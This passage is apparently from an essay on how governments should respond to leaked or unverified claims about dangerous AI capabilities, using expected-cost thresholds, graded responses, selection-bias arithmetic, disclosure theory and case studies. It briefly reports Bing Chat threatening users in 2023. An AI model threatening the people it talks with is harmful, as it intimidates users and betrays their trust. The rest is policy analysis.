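Experts seem to want thresholds that outsiders can check. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in September and October 2024. 166 people took part and 116 finished. The statement that external actors should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average rating, 1.56. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54.

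Respondents firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also included academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). To judge whether a system has exceeded a threshold, they favored accredited third parties (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

Survey respondents agreed that exceeding a capability threshold should lead to extra safeguards (an average score of 1.23), but they were divided on stronger responses. Using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development averaged 0.50, and only defining some thresholds by training compute produced more disagreement. Support for a pause was higher (0.83) when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The average was zero for automatically blocking deployment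 when a model exceeds a risk threshold, defined by the probability and severity of harm. Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than the rest of telling an independent public body that a model had exceeded a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

These answers support only part of the case for waiting, because someone can want thresholds that outsiders can check and still want precautions during the check. The survey also predates the alarms of 2025 and 2026, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

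### When only the developer can run the test

Waiting is hardest to defend when employees report that an unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks by itself and nobody outside the company has access to the model. Suppose the company promises an independent evaluation after the launch. Until that evaluation is done, a rule that depends on verified evidence would not oblige the company to do anything.

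Casper and colleagues give reasons to expect such behavior. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents can help an opponent in court. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not list. Those ties are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

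Their remedy is consistent with much of the case for waiting. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models that a company may never release, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025 fully required independent risk assessments.

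A government with these powers could answer the employees' report by demanding the test records and sending in its own evaluators. It would still have to wait for verification, but the developer would have less control over how long the wait lasted. Casper and colleagues consider process rules a light burden. That is plausible for registration, but less plausible for a two-month outside test when a company has only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

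The developer might still stall the test, and it would benefit from doing so if restrictions had to wait for its cooperation. It is better for restrictions to apply automatically after a deadline. Missing evidence then counts against the developer, which makes the rule a rule-out standard with a grace period. Advocates of verification who accept the deadline also accept that a government must sometimes act on an unverified claim. A grace period of a few weeks may be tolerable for a model that a handful of staff use under tight security. It would be far too long if the tests themselves could cause harm, as they did at Hugging Face, or if thieves had a realistic chance of copying the weights.

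## The case for discounting the leak and responding in steps

The third view goes further than a grace period in compromising between acting and waiting. Its supporters treat belief and action as separate questions. An official who hears a leak might raise the estimated chance of a dangerous capability from 10% to 20%, after allowing for how the evidence was selected. That is ample reason to ask the developer for its test records, but not a good reason to halt a release. People who argue about whether a leak is "enough to act on" often have one drastic response in mind and overlook the milder ones.

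### The cost rule

How high a probability must be to justify a response depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss from failing to act when the capability is present. Acting is a mistake only if the capability is absent, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C. Failing to act is a mistake only if the capability is present, so its expected cost is p × L. Acting is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

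act when p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is 50, in arbitrary units. Isolating the systems where staff test the model costs 1, so it is justified if the probability is above 1/51, or about 2%. Delaying the release costs 20 and is justified above 20/70, or about 29%. A sweeping restriction, such as a ban on a whole line of research, costs 200 and is justified above 200/250, or 80%.

The leak in the earlier example raised the probability of a dangerous hacking ability from 10% to about 47%, enough to justify a delay but not the sweeping restriction. Isolation was already justified at 10%, before the leak, so it should have been a standing precaution.

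If the starting probability is 10%, a leak needs a likelihood ratio above 3.6 to justify the delay and above 36 to justify the restriction. Two officials who put the ratio at 4 and at 30 should therefore both delay the release without imposing the restriction, even though they disagree widely about the strength of the evidence. If adjusting for selection lowers the ratio to 2, the probability rises to only 18%, which doesn't justify the delay either.

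The example is simpler than a real decision in two ways. It assumes that every measure prevents the same loss. If isolating the test systems would prevent only a tenth of that loss, L is 5 for that measure and the required probability rises from 2% to 17%, so even a measure with minor drawbacks may not be worth taking. The example also ignores what a developer loses from a delay that turns out to have been necessary. L should therefore be the harm that a measure prevents minus the loss that the measure itself causes when it is needed.

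### When nobody can estimate the loss

An obvious objection is that nobody knows L. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) address this problem in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Other industries already use such thresholds to limit the probability and severity of harm. Under US aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still "highly unreliable".

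The uncertainty strongly affects some decisions. A delay costing 20 needs a probability of 80% if L is 5, but only about 4% if L is 500. Officials whose estimates of L are that far apart will disagree about nearly every delay, and they can't use the formula to resolve the disagreement.

But it can show where the disagreement matters. At a probability of 47%, isolating the test systems is worthwhile if L is above about 1.1, the delay if L is above 22.5, and the sweeping restriction only if L is above 225. Someone who thinks L is somewhere between 30 and 200 doesn't need a better estimate to choose among these three. Britain's nuclear regulator also uses bands. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million, which leaves a hundredfold range for judgment.

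Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Companies would use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those. For leaks, this means officials can do the arithmetic in advance, debating L before any company's launch depends on the answer and writing down the conditions that follow. They should not take L from the developer, which could supply a low figure to make every costly measure look unjustified.

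### A ladder of responses

The same arithmetic gives a sequence of responses, each costing more and needing better evidence than the last. The costs and dates below are illustrative, and L is still 50.

| Step | Cost and probability needed | Evidence standard | Deadline | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the claim | Almost nothing | The claim names a model and a capability | Same day | 90 days without new evidence |
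| Demand data | C = 0.5, above 1% | The source plausibly had access | Developer answers in 3 working days | 30 days |
| Commission a test | C = 3, above 6% | The records are missing or fail to rule out the claim | Testers report in 3 weeks | On delivery of the report |
| Restrict temporarily | C = 20, above 29% | Test results support the claim, or the developer has blocked the test | In force within 48 hours | 30 days |
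| Impose lasting rules | C = 200, above 80% | A published independent test confirms the claim | Decision within 6 months | 2 years |

The evidence standard is needed because a probability alone is too easy to adjust. An official who wants to restrict a model can always write down 30%, but others can check whether a test took place. The deadlines work like the grace period in the previous section. A developer's silence should also raise the estimate somewhat, because a developer with reassuring records has good reason to share them.

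The third step is often underfunded. In the 47% case, officials without a test would not impose the sweeping restriction, and the expected loss would be 47% of 50, or 23.5. With the invented test from the previous section, which detects 90% of capable models and wrongly flags 5% of the others, they would restrict only after a positive result. They would then have a 2.6% chance of losing 200 to a needless restriction and a 4.7% chance of losing 50 to a missed capability, for a total expected loss of about 7.6. Excluding any harm during testing, the test is worth about 16, more than five times its assumed cost.

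A test is useless if no result would change the decision. If a leaked claim has a 1% chance of being true before testing, even a positive result would raise that only to about 15%, which is too low to justify a delay. Officials considering a delay would do better to log such a claim and have the testers work on something else.

Critics can still object that a ladder would lead to endless small responses, since almost any rumor would justify the bottom steps. Suppose an office receives 200 claims a year and demands data each time, at a total cost of 100, and that following up a true claim prevents a loss of 50. If 2% of the claims are true, the office prevents losses of 200. If only 0.3% are true, it prevents losses of 30, which is less than the follow-up cost. The office can find out its own rate by recording which claims turn out to be true. It should also combine claims about the same model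 and capability into one file, because following up ten rumors about one danger can prevent only one loss.

Small responses can also become a way to avoid a decision. Ordering a second test is easier than delaying a launch or telling worried employees that their claim was wrong, so the file should close on its expiry date unless the evidence has met the standard for the next step.

### Combining sources of unequal quality

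Someone still has to combine a leak, an internal score and an expert's opinion into a single probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose doing this with Bayesian networks. They object that developers' existing cyber thresholds are mostly yes/no cut-offs, which are hard to update as evidence comes in. Many also depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few thresholds have used numbers. Magic's includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI suggested a more than twofold time saving on key hacking tasks in an early version of its framework, but later dropped that figure.

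A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. To build one, analysts break a threshold into parts they can estimate, such as whether a model's attack code is expert quality. They draw an arrow from each variable to those it influences, then set starting probabilities for variables with no incoming arrows. For every other variable, they state how likely each outcome is given the variables that influence it. When new evidence arrives about one variable, software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the others.

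Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would use expert estimates, each weighted as if it came from a certain number of trials. Suppose an expert thinks a model succeeds at some step of an attack 30% of the time, and the analysts give that opinion the weight of 10 trials, so it counts as 3 successes in 10. If 20 real trials produce 12 successes, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. If the analysts had given the opinion the weight of 100 trials, the same data would have raised the estimate only to 35%.

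Jackson and colleagues weight each expert's estimate by the expert's confidence in it, which is a weakness because confident people are often wrong. Analysts could instead weight experts by how well they have done on questions with known answers. They would also need to give an anonymous claim much less weight than a logged test.

Networks are especially useful when several reports share a source. Two independent articles, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would together raise a 10% estimate to 88%, enough for the sweeping restriction. If the second article only repeats what the same employees told the first reporter, the estimate should stay at 47%, where the first article left it. A network can represent this with arrows from the employees' account to both articles, so that the software doesn't count the account twice.

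The method is still largely untried for AI. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with phishing and expect early networks to answer only narrow questions. Many of the probabilities would come from experts, so the final figure could look more precise than it is. But people who disagree with the result can at least identify which probability they would change.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

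In early December 2026, governments had to respond to AI findings whose details the public could not see. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two days later, US officials disclosed that AI companies had also found weaknesses in some encryption already in use. In a joint statement published by the US National Security Agency, the officials said these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a fast upgrade. They did not identify the affected encryption.

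Those two positions are compatible under the cost rule, although the agencies published no such calculation. Organizations were going to replace the old encryption anyway. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that in October the US standards agency NIST had set a final date of 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031. The harm from a false alarm would therefore come mostly from hurrying the replacement. Moving too late could do serious and partly irreversible harm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means.

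The advice also came in steps. The NSA told operators of national security systems to list where they use the vulnerable kinds of encryption and deal with equipment they cannot update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Making this list takes few resources and will be useful whatever the secret findings are. For systems that cannot switch yet, the NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap. NIST (2026) told organizations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems, where L is largest.

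Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded differently to the two sets of findings. After Anthropic published its research, the NCSC advised organizations to keep their existing timelines, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). After the warning about encryption now in use, it urged organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

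This was stronger evidence than an ordinary leak. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the companies had given their findings to the US government and that the NCSC's technology chief called the discovery new and valid. The technology chief said the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, but did not say whether British experts had tested it themselves. The episode therefore supports a graded response by officials who can examine the evidence, but is less useful for deciding how they should respond to a rumor.

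Everyone else had to rely on the officials' word and on clues. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) recounts that one software maintainer tried to infer the affected algorithm from those the NSA's guidance singled out. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) describes other people's fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a better clue on 5 December, when they announced that they would move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Both companies know what the findings are and will have to pay for the change, so the new date is more informative than the wording of a press release.

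Soghoian warns that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and can take important systems down. C therefore depends on the pace of the migration. Evidence that justifies making a list this week may not justify replacing a hospital's software by next month.

### Restrictions that outlast their reason

The same episode gives some support to the fear that temporary steps become permanent. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, is itself based on a leak from two anonymous sources. They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause began in October, and the report gives no end date for any of them. By early December, the sources said, the NSA was considering lasting rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant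 findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If foreign developers soon make the same discoveries, a lasting restriction may prevent little harm. It could then do more harm than good, in which case it would not be justified even if everyone were certain that the capability exists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's authority to decide how companies conduct such research, which he called a "huge national security issue".

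Officials also have a personal reason to keep restrictions in place. An official who lifts one will be blamed if harm follows, while few people will notice the research that a renewal prevented. An expiry date helps because the restriction ends unless somebody defends it. Someone other than the official who imposed the restriction should decide whether to renew it, and should require evidence that was not available the first time.

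The decision should also consider the whole series of renewals. Each 30-day restriction in the example costs 20 and seems to prevent a loss of 50. But if the harm would still occur once the restrictions ended, ten consecutive terms would cost 200 and only postpone that one loss. A restriction that is likely to be renewed repeatedly in this way should have to meet the standard for a lasting rule.

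Outside researchers can't judge whether a further pause is necessary while the cryptographic findings remain classified. An independent reviewer would need a security clearance and access to the findings, and should not work for the NSA.

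## How much a selected result should change a forecast

The cost rule is only as good as the probability that officials put into it, and a leak can easily mislead them about that probability. People tend to ask how likely a model would be to get the leaked score. But what they have learned is that someone released the score, so the likelihood ratio has to compare how probable the release was in each case:

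likelihood ratio = probability of this release if the claim is true / probability of this release if the claim is false

### One pass from ten tests

The forecaster in the earlier example gives a 10% chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack by itself. Suppose a model with this ability passes a test 80% of the time, and a model without it passes 10% of the time. If the developer commits to running the test once and publishing the result either way, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8 and, as before, raises the estimate to 47%.

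Now suppose the developer's staff run ten such tests, with independent results. An employee who sees all the results leaks one pass, if there is one, and nothing else. A model with the ability is almost certain to pass at least once, since the chance of ten failures is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. A model without it fails all ten tests with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so it passes at least once 65% of the time. The leak is therefore only about 1.5 times (1 / 0.65) as probable if the model has the ability as if it doesn't, and the estimate rises to only about 15%.

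The other nine results would probably have shown whether the model has the ability. A model with the ability passes eight of the ten tests on average, and a model without it passes one. A forecaster who learned that the leaked pass was the only one would lower the estimated probability that the model has the ability to about one in a million.

A temporary restriction requires a probability above 29% on the previous section's ladder of responses. An estimate of 47% meets that condition, although officials would also need to see supporting test results. An estimate of 15% justifies demanding the developer's records and commissioning a test, but so did the original 10%. The leak is still useful because officials learn from it which model and ability to ask about.

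The leaked pass loses its value quickly as the number of tests grows:

| Tests run | Likelihood ratio of one leaked pass | Estimate after the leak | Above 29%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 47% | Yes |
| 2 | 5.1 | 36% | Yes |
| 3 | 3.7 | 29% | Barely |
| 5 | 2.4 | 21% | No |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15% | No |
| 20 | 1.1 | 11% | No |

### How the result got out

The ratio of 1.5 assumes that somebody searched all ten results for a pass. Suppose instead that each pass has a 5% chance of becoming public by mistake, and that failures never become public. A model with the ability produces about eight times as many passes as one without it, so there are more chances for a leak. If exactly one pass comes out, the likelihood ratio is about 5.8 and the estimate rises to 39%. The same sentence in a newspaper can therefore justify an estimate of 15% if an employee went looking for the pass, or 39% if a badly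 configured website exposed it.

If there was only one test and the leaker reports its result accurately, a preference for leaking bad news leaves the ratio at 8, because it raises the chance that a pass is leaked by the same proportion whether or not the model has the ability. The preference weakens the evidence when the leaker has several results to choose from or is willing to exaggerate one. Suppose the leaker always reports a pass, and also describes one failure in five as a pass because the model came close. The probability of a reported pass is then 84% if the model has the ability and 28% if it doesn't. This ratio of 3 raises the estimate to only 25%.

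Evidence that goes against the leaker's interest can be very strong. If a model takes two tests and a source who wants to reassure people, and would have released any failure, releases a pass, the model presumably passed both. The likelihood ratio is then 8 × 8, or 64, and the estimate rises to 88%. The same pass would raise it only to 36% if the source wanted to alarm people. It is often hard to know what a source wants.

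The right update also depends on what the hidden tests measured. If the ten tests covered ten unrelated abilities, a leaked pass on the hacking test would keep its ratio of 8, because the other nine results would provide no evidence about hacking. But such leaks would be common. If each ability has a 10% chance of being present, the developer would get at least one pass about 84% of the time, and slightly more than half of the passes would be false alarms. A reader who took one of them as a sign of general progress would repeat the ten-test mistake.

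### When outsiders don't know how many tests there were

Outsiders rarely know how many tests a developer ran. Suppose a forecaster thinks one test and ten tests are equally likely, and that the employee would leak a pass in either case. The forecaster should then put the probability that the model has the ability at 21%. Averaging the estimates for one test (47%) and ten tests (15%) gives 31%, which is too high because the leak is evidence that the developer ran many tests. A model without the ability is far more likely to produce a pass in ten attempts than in one. The difference matters here because only the higher figure would justify a temporary restriction. Asking the developer how many tests it ran may therefore be more useful than asking for further details of the one that leaked.

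Correlation between tests can strengthen or weaken the evidence. If the ten tests were nearly identical, the model would pass or fail them together, so searching through them would give the employee no extra chances to find a lucky pass, and the ratio would return to 8.

Several passes reported by one source are weaker evidence if the results are correlated. Passes in three planned, independent tests have a combined likelihood ratio of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, which raises a 10% estimate to 98%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that would let any model pass all three, such as answers that leaked into the training data. The ratio is then about 10.5, and the estimate rises only to 54%. When a shared flaw is a realistic possibility, a fourth test with the same flaw adds little, and a test of a different design is worth more.

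A second article that relies on the same employee as the first should not move the estimate, but often nobody outside the newsroom can tell whether two articles share a source. Suppose the first source accurately reported the only test planned at the time, which put the estimate at 47%. A second source then describes a pass, and there is an even chance that this is a separate planned test rather than the first one retold. The estimate should rise to about 59%, compared with 88% if the second test were known to be separate.

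### What silence means

A developer can often refute a false claim by showing its records, so people may reasonably wonder why it hasn't. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzed this kind of situation as a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

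For example, suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a regulator knows that every developer has a score. If no developer published, the regulator would assume that each score was 50, the average. Every developer with a score above 50 would then do better by publishing. The scores still hidden would average 25, so developers above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the worst had any reason to keep quiet.

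Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favorable results, and the buyer assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. The employee who leaks one pass out of ten is much like this salesman, and a reader who arrives at 15% reasons like the buyer. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many results exist. Milgrom mentioned that a buyer might be unable to verify that number but didn't explore the case.

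*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines a closely related problem, why managers are reluctant to release information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One of his explanations is that managers sometimes have no information, and investors can't tell them from managers who are hiding something.

Suppose that a quarter of developers in the safety-score example have never run the test. Developers with scores below about 33 can now stay silent without being worse off. Half of the silent developers have no score, and their models would average 50 if tested. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. The regulator cannot tell the two groups apart, so it assumes a score of about 33 for every silent developer, and a developer with a score of 20 gains by not disclosing it.

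The same uncertainty affects what an official should conclude when a developer doesn't answer a request for its records. Suppose the official gives the claim a 15% chance of being true after the leak. Suppose also that a developer would release records that refute the claim 80% of the time and would never release records that support it. If the official knows that records exist, silence is five times as probable when the claim is true and raises the estimate to 46%. If there is an even chance that no records exist, silence raises it only to 22%. Requiring developers to register tests before running them would therefore let outsiders know both that a result existed and how many others there were.

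A developer may also have innocent reasons for withholding a result. Publishing exactly how its model broke into a browser could help attackers. Showing the records to an official in private avoids most of that risk, so refusing to do that is more suspicious than refusing to publish. Which results are unfavorable also depends on the audience. A developer that withholds a hacking score may be hiding a high score from regulators or a disappointing one from investors, and these two possibilities should move the forecast in opposite directions.

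A leak may also lead the developer to say more. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models managers who release only sufficiently favorable news. In that model, public information from other sources can lead managers to disclose more.

### Whether people allow for selection

Milgrom's buyer is extremely skeptical, but experiments suggest that many real people are not. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions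 about it correctly before starting.

In one task, a participant who first saw 150 and guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70 in this setup. The best estimate was therefore 110, while the visible numbers alone averaged 130. The 74 people who faced this selection problem answered 119 on average. A control group of 38 people saw the same information plus a 70 in place of each missing number, and they averaged 110.

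Across eight tasks, Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 means correct reasoning and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers. People who faced selection scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. But about half of the participants followed a reasonably consistent method, and 87% of those were at one end of the scale or the other, either correcting fully for the missing numbers or ignoring them completely.

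Enke also tested why people made the mistake. Many participants seem never to have thought about the numbers they could not see. An on-screen reminder to think about them cut neglect by about half, so difficult arithmetic was not the main reason. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased neglect, even when the missing numbers were just as easy to work out. Telling people the right answers after each of several practice rounds didn't help.

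Other experiments had similar results. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants decided whether to disclose private information to others, who then acted on what they had or had not received. As the theory predicts, senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. But many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found that people in an investment game who could learn from others' outcomes strongly neglected selection, which made them too optimistic. The bias was weaker when different people's information was more closely correlated.

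The participants in these experiments weren't forecasting AI, and professional forecasters may do better. But an error of the size Enke found would matter. In the ten-test example, someone who corrected halfway for selection would end up near 31%, between the naive 47% and the correct 15%, and just above the level that justifies a restriction. Enke's participants also knew exactly how the computer selected what to show them, an advantage that readers of a leak don't have.

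Some readers may make the opposite mistake and dismiss every leak as selected. If the developer ran only one test, a reader who assumed ten would raise the forecast only to 15% when the evidence supported 47%. Enke's reminder suggests that readers could reduce both errors somewhat by writing down what other results probably exist, and roughly how many, before changing the forecast.

### An interim result that faded

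A trial of the weight-loss drug naltrexone-bupropion is an unusually clear example of a favorable early result that became public and was then followed by more data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was worried that the drug might harm the heart, so it required a trial that would first rule out a doubling of major cardiovascular events (heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths) and later a 40% increase. The planned total was 378 events. The sponsor and the FDA agreed to keep the results of the first analysis, after about a quarter of those events, confidential until the trial ended.

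Nissen, Wolski and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*, describe a trial of 8,910 people. At the first look at the data, 59 people taking a placebo and 35 taking the drug had had a major cardiovascular event. The hazard ratio, which is roughly the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on the placebo, was 0.59. The original sponsor, Orexigen, disclosed this result in a patent and a securities filing in March 2015, while the trial was still running. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk, and news outlets reported that the drug benefited the heart.

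By then the next look was complete, with 102 events on the placebo and 90 on the drug, and the hazard ratio had risen to 0.88. It was 0.95 when the trial ended, after 64% of the planned events. Between the first look and the end of the trial, 65 more people on the placebo and 84 more on the drug had an event. Chance could explain that gap, but the later data did not support the claimed benefit.

The most striking component of the first look's headline figure was cardiovascular deaths, with 19 on the placebo and 5 on the drug. Nissen and colleagues found something the headline figure did not show: nearly all of this difference came from people who had already stopped taking their assigned pills, which makes it hard to credit the drug.

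The selection occurred when Orexigen decided to publish. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that the apparent 41% reduction led Orexigen to make the filings. A hazard ratio of 1.1 at the first look would not have supported a patent for protecting the heart, so the public would probably have heard nothing until the trial ended.

Trials that stop early because of a good result overstate benefits for much the same reason. Suppose a drug really prevents 20% of events, and researchers will stop after 94 events if the result is at least as good as the naltrexone-bupropion trial's first interim result. About one trial in ten would meet that threshold by luck, and each would report a reduction of at least 41%, about twice the true effect. To guard against this, researchers require much stronger evidence to stop early. The naltrexone-bupropion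 trial could stop for benefit at the halfway point only if the evidence was overwhelming, and Nissen and colleagues reported the halfway result with a 99.7% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%.

A preliminary AI score resembles an interim look at a drug trial if staff test a model repeatedly during training and someone leaks an unusually high result. But a model usually improves as training continues, while a drug's true effect stays much the same during a trial. A leaked score may therefore exaggerate what the model could do that day and still understate what it will do at release, so forecasters shouldn't assume that later scores will be lower just because the early one was selected.

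The release also damaged the trial. Its academic leaders decided they could no longer complete it reliably and recommended stopping in May 2015. They published the halfway data to correct the impression that the drug protected the heart. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Controversial Study Evaluating Cardiovascular Safety Of Anti-Obesity Drug Is Inconclusive* (2016), the trial confirmed that the drug did not double the risk but could not rule out a 40% increase, and the FDA required a new trial whose results were three to four years away. A later review, *Obesity Medications and Their Impact on Cardiovascular Health*, still described the drug's cardiovascular effects as uncertain.

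AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study* quotes a commentary in which Sharfstein and Psaty warned that repeated breaches might force the FDA to require full safety studies before approving any drug of this kind. A leak that includes test questions could similarly delay AI evaluators, because the test would no longer be held out and they would have to build a new one before checking the claim.

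## Did prediction markets overreact to leaked exit polls and to LK-99?

Enke's participants made their estimates alone. Traders on a prediction market can lose money by ignoring missing evidence, and anyone who notices others ignoring it can profit by betting against them. If that works, the price already accounts for selection, and an official could use it instead of estimating a likelihood ratio. Two well-known episodes suggest that it doesn't always work, because traders moved sharply on early evidence that turned out to be wrong. It is harder to tell whether they overreacted, since a forecast can respond correctly to the available evidence and still move away from the eventual outcome.

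### Election day 2004

In 2004 the betting site TradeSports ran a market on whether George W. Bush would win re-election. People traded more than $3.5 million of contracts on Bush and his opponent, John Kerry, on election day and in the early hours of the next morning. On the afternoon of election day, websites leaked early exit polls (surveys asking people leaving polling stations how they voted) that pointed to a Kerry victory.

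Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, recorded the TradeSports price every ten minutes. A blogger who had followed the markets live gave further prices in Daniel (2004), in *The Wisdom of Crowds who don’t check facts*. Together they give this course of events:

| Eastern time | Chance of a Bush win on TradeSports | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | About 55% | Voting is under way |
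| 3 to 4 pm | Falls by 12 points | Websites leak the first exit polls |
| 5:30 pm | About 30% | The fall ends |
| 6:30 pm | 29% | The smaller Iowa Electronic Markets show about 22% |
| 8:30 pm | About 30% | The price starts to rise as officials count votes |
| 9:09 pm | 40% | |
| 9:38 pm | About 45% | |
| Midnight | 95% | |

The exit polls were still wrong after the betting price had corrected. Smithson recalls in *November 2nd 2004* that at 1:05 am CNN was still showing an exit poll with Kerry ahead in Ohio, the state he had to win. Smithson puts the betting in the UK alone at about £25 million. Many gamblers there lost heavily, and the head of one spread-betting company called the night one of the firm's most profitable sessions ever. The co-director of the exit polls later said that Kerry voters had been keener than Bush voters to take part. Women also made up 58% of the early sample.

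Daniel concluded that the markets had done about as badly as the exit polls that day and had added no information to them. The economist Justin Wolfers, who had helped record the TradeSports prices, defended the traders in the comments below the post. He believed the full exit polls covered 13,660 people, though he didn't know how many the leaked figures included. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Anyone who took the polls at face value would therefore have given Bush almost no chance, but traders still gave him 25% to 30%.

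Bayes' rule shows how much weight traders put on the leak. Lowering Bush's chance of winning from 55% to 30% means treating the polls as about 2.9 times more probable if Kerry was winning than if Bush was. Suppose leaked polls would show Kerry ahead 90% of the time when he was winning. A ratio of 2.9 is then correct if they would also show him ahead 32% of the time when he was losing. That error rate already implies little trust in exit polls. Perhaps traders should have trusted them even less, because similar events during the 2000 election, described by Snowberg and colleagues, had given them a recent reason for doubt. But the fall to 30% looks defensible given what people knew at the time.

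The much larger stock market reacted the same way, and sooner. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1% on the leak and rose by about 1.5% during the count. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, most of the fall in stocks came between 2:50 and 3:30 pm, while prices on TradeSports kept falling until 5:30. Wolfers admitted that a skeptic could call this comparing one foolish crowd with another.

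Comparing the sizes of the moves provides a slightly better check. In the afternoon, stocks fell by 1% while Bush's chances fell by 25 points, which implies that stocks would rise by 4% if he went from certain defeat to certain victory. The same calculation for the evening gives 2.5%. If TradeSports had overreacted to the leak and the stock market had not, the afternoon figure should have been smaller than the evening one. It was larger, although chance could explain the difference. So there is no sign that TradeSports overreacted more than the stock market, but a mistake that both markets made would not show up in this comparison.

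### LK-99, July and August 2023

The LK-99 episode lasted weeks rather than hours. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but every known one needs either very low temperatures or extreme pressure. In late July 2023, a Korean team posted preprints (papers that no journal has yet reviewed) reporting that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure.

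The forum thread *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* (2023) followed the news day by day. On 26 July it quoted the chemist Derek Lowe, who noted that all earlier claims of this kind had failed. He added that LK-99 looked easy to make, so other laboratories would confirm or refute the claim very quickly.

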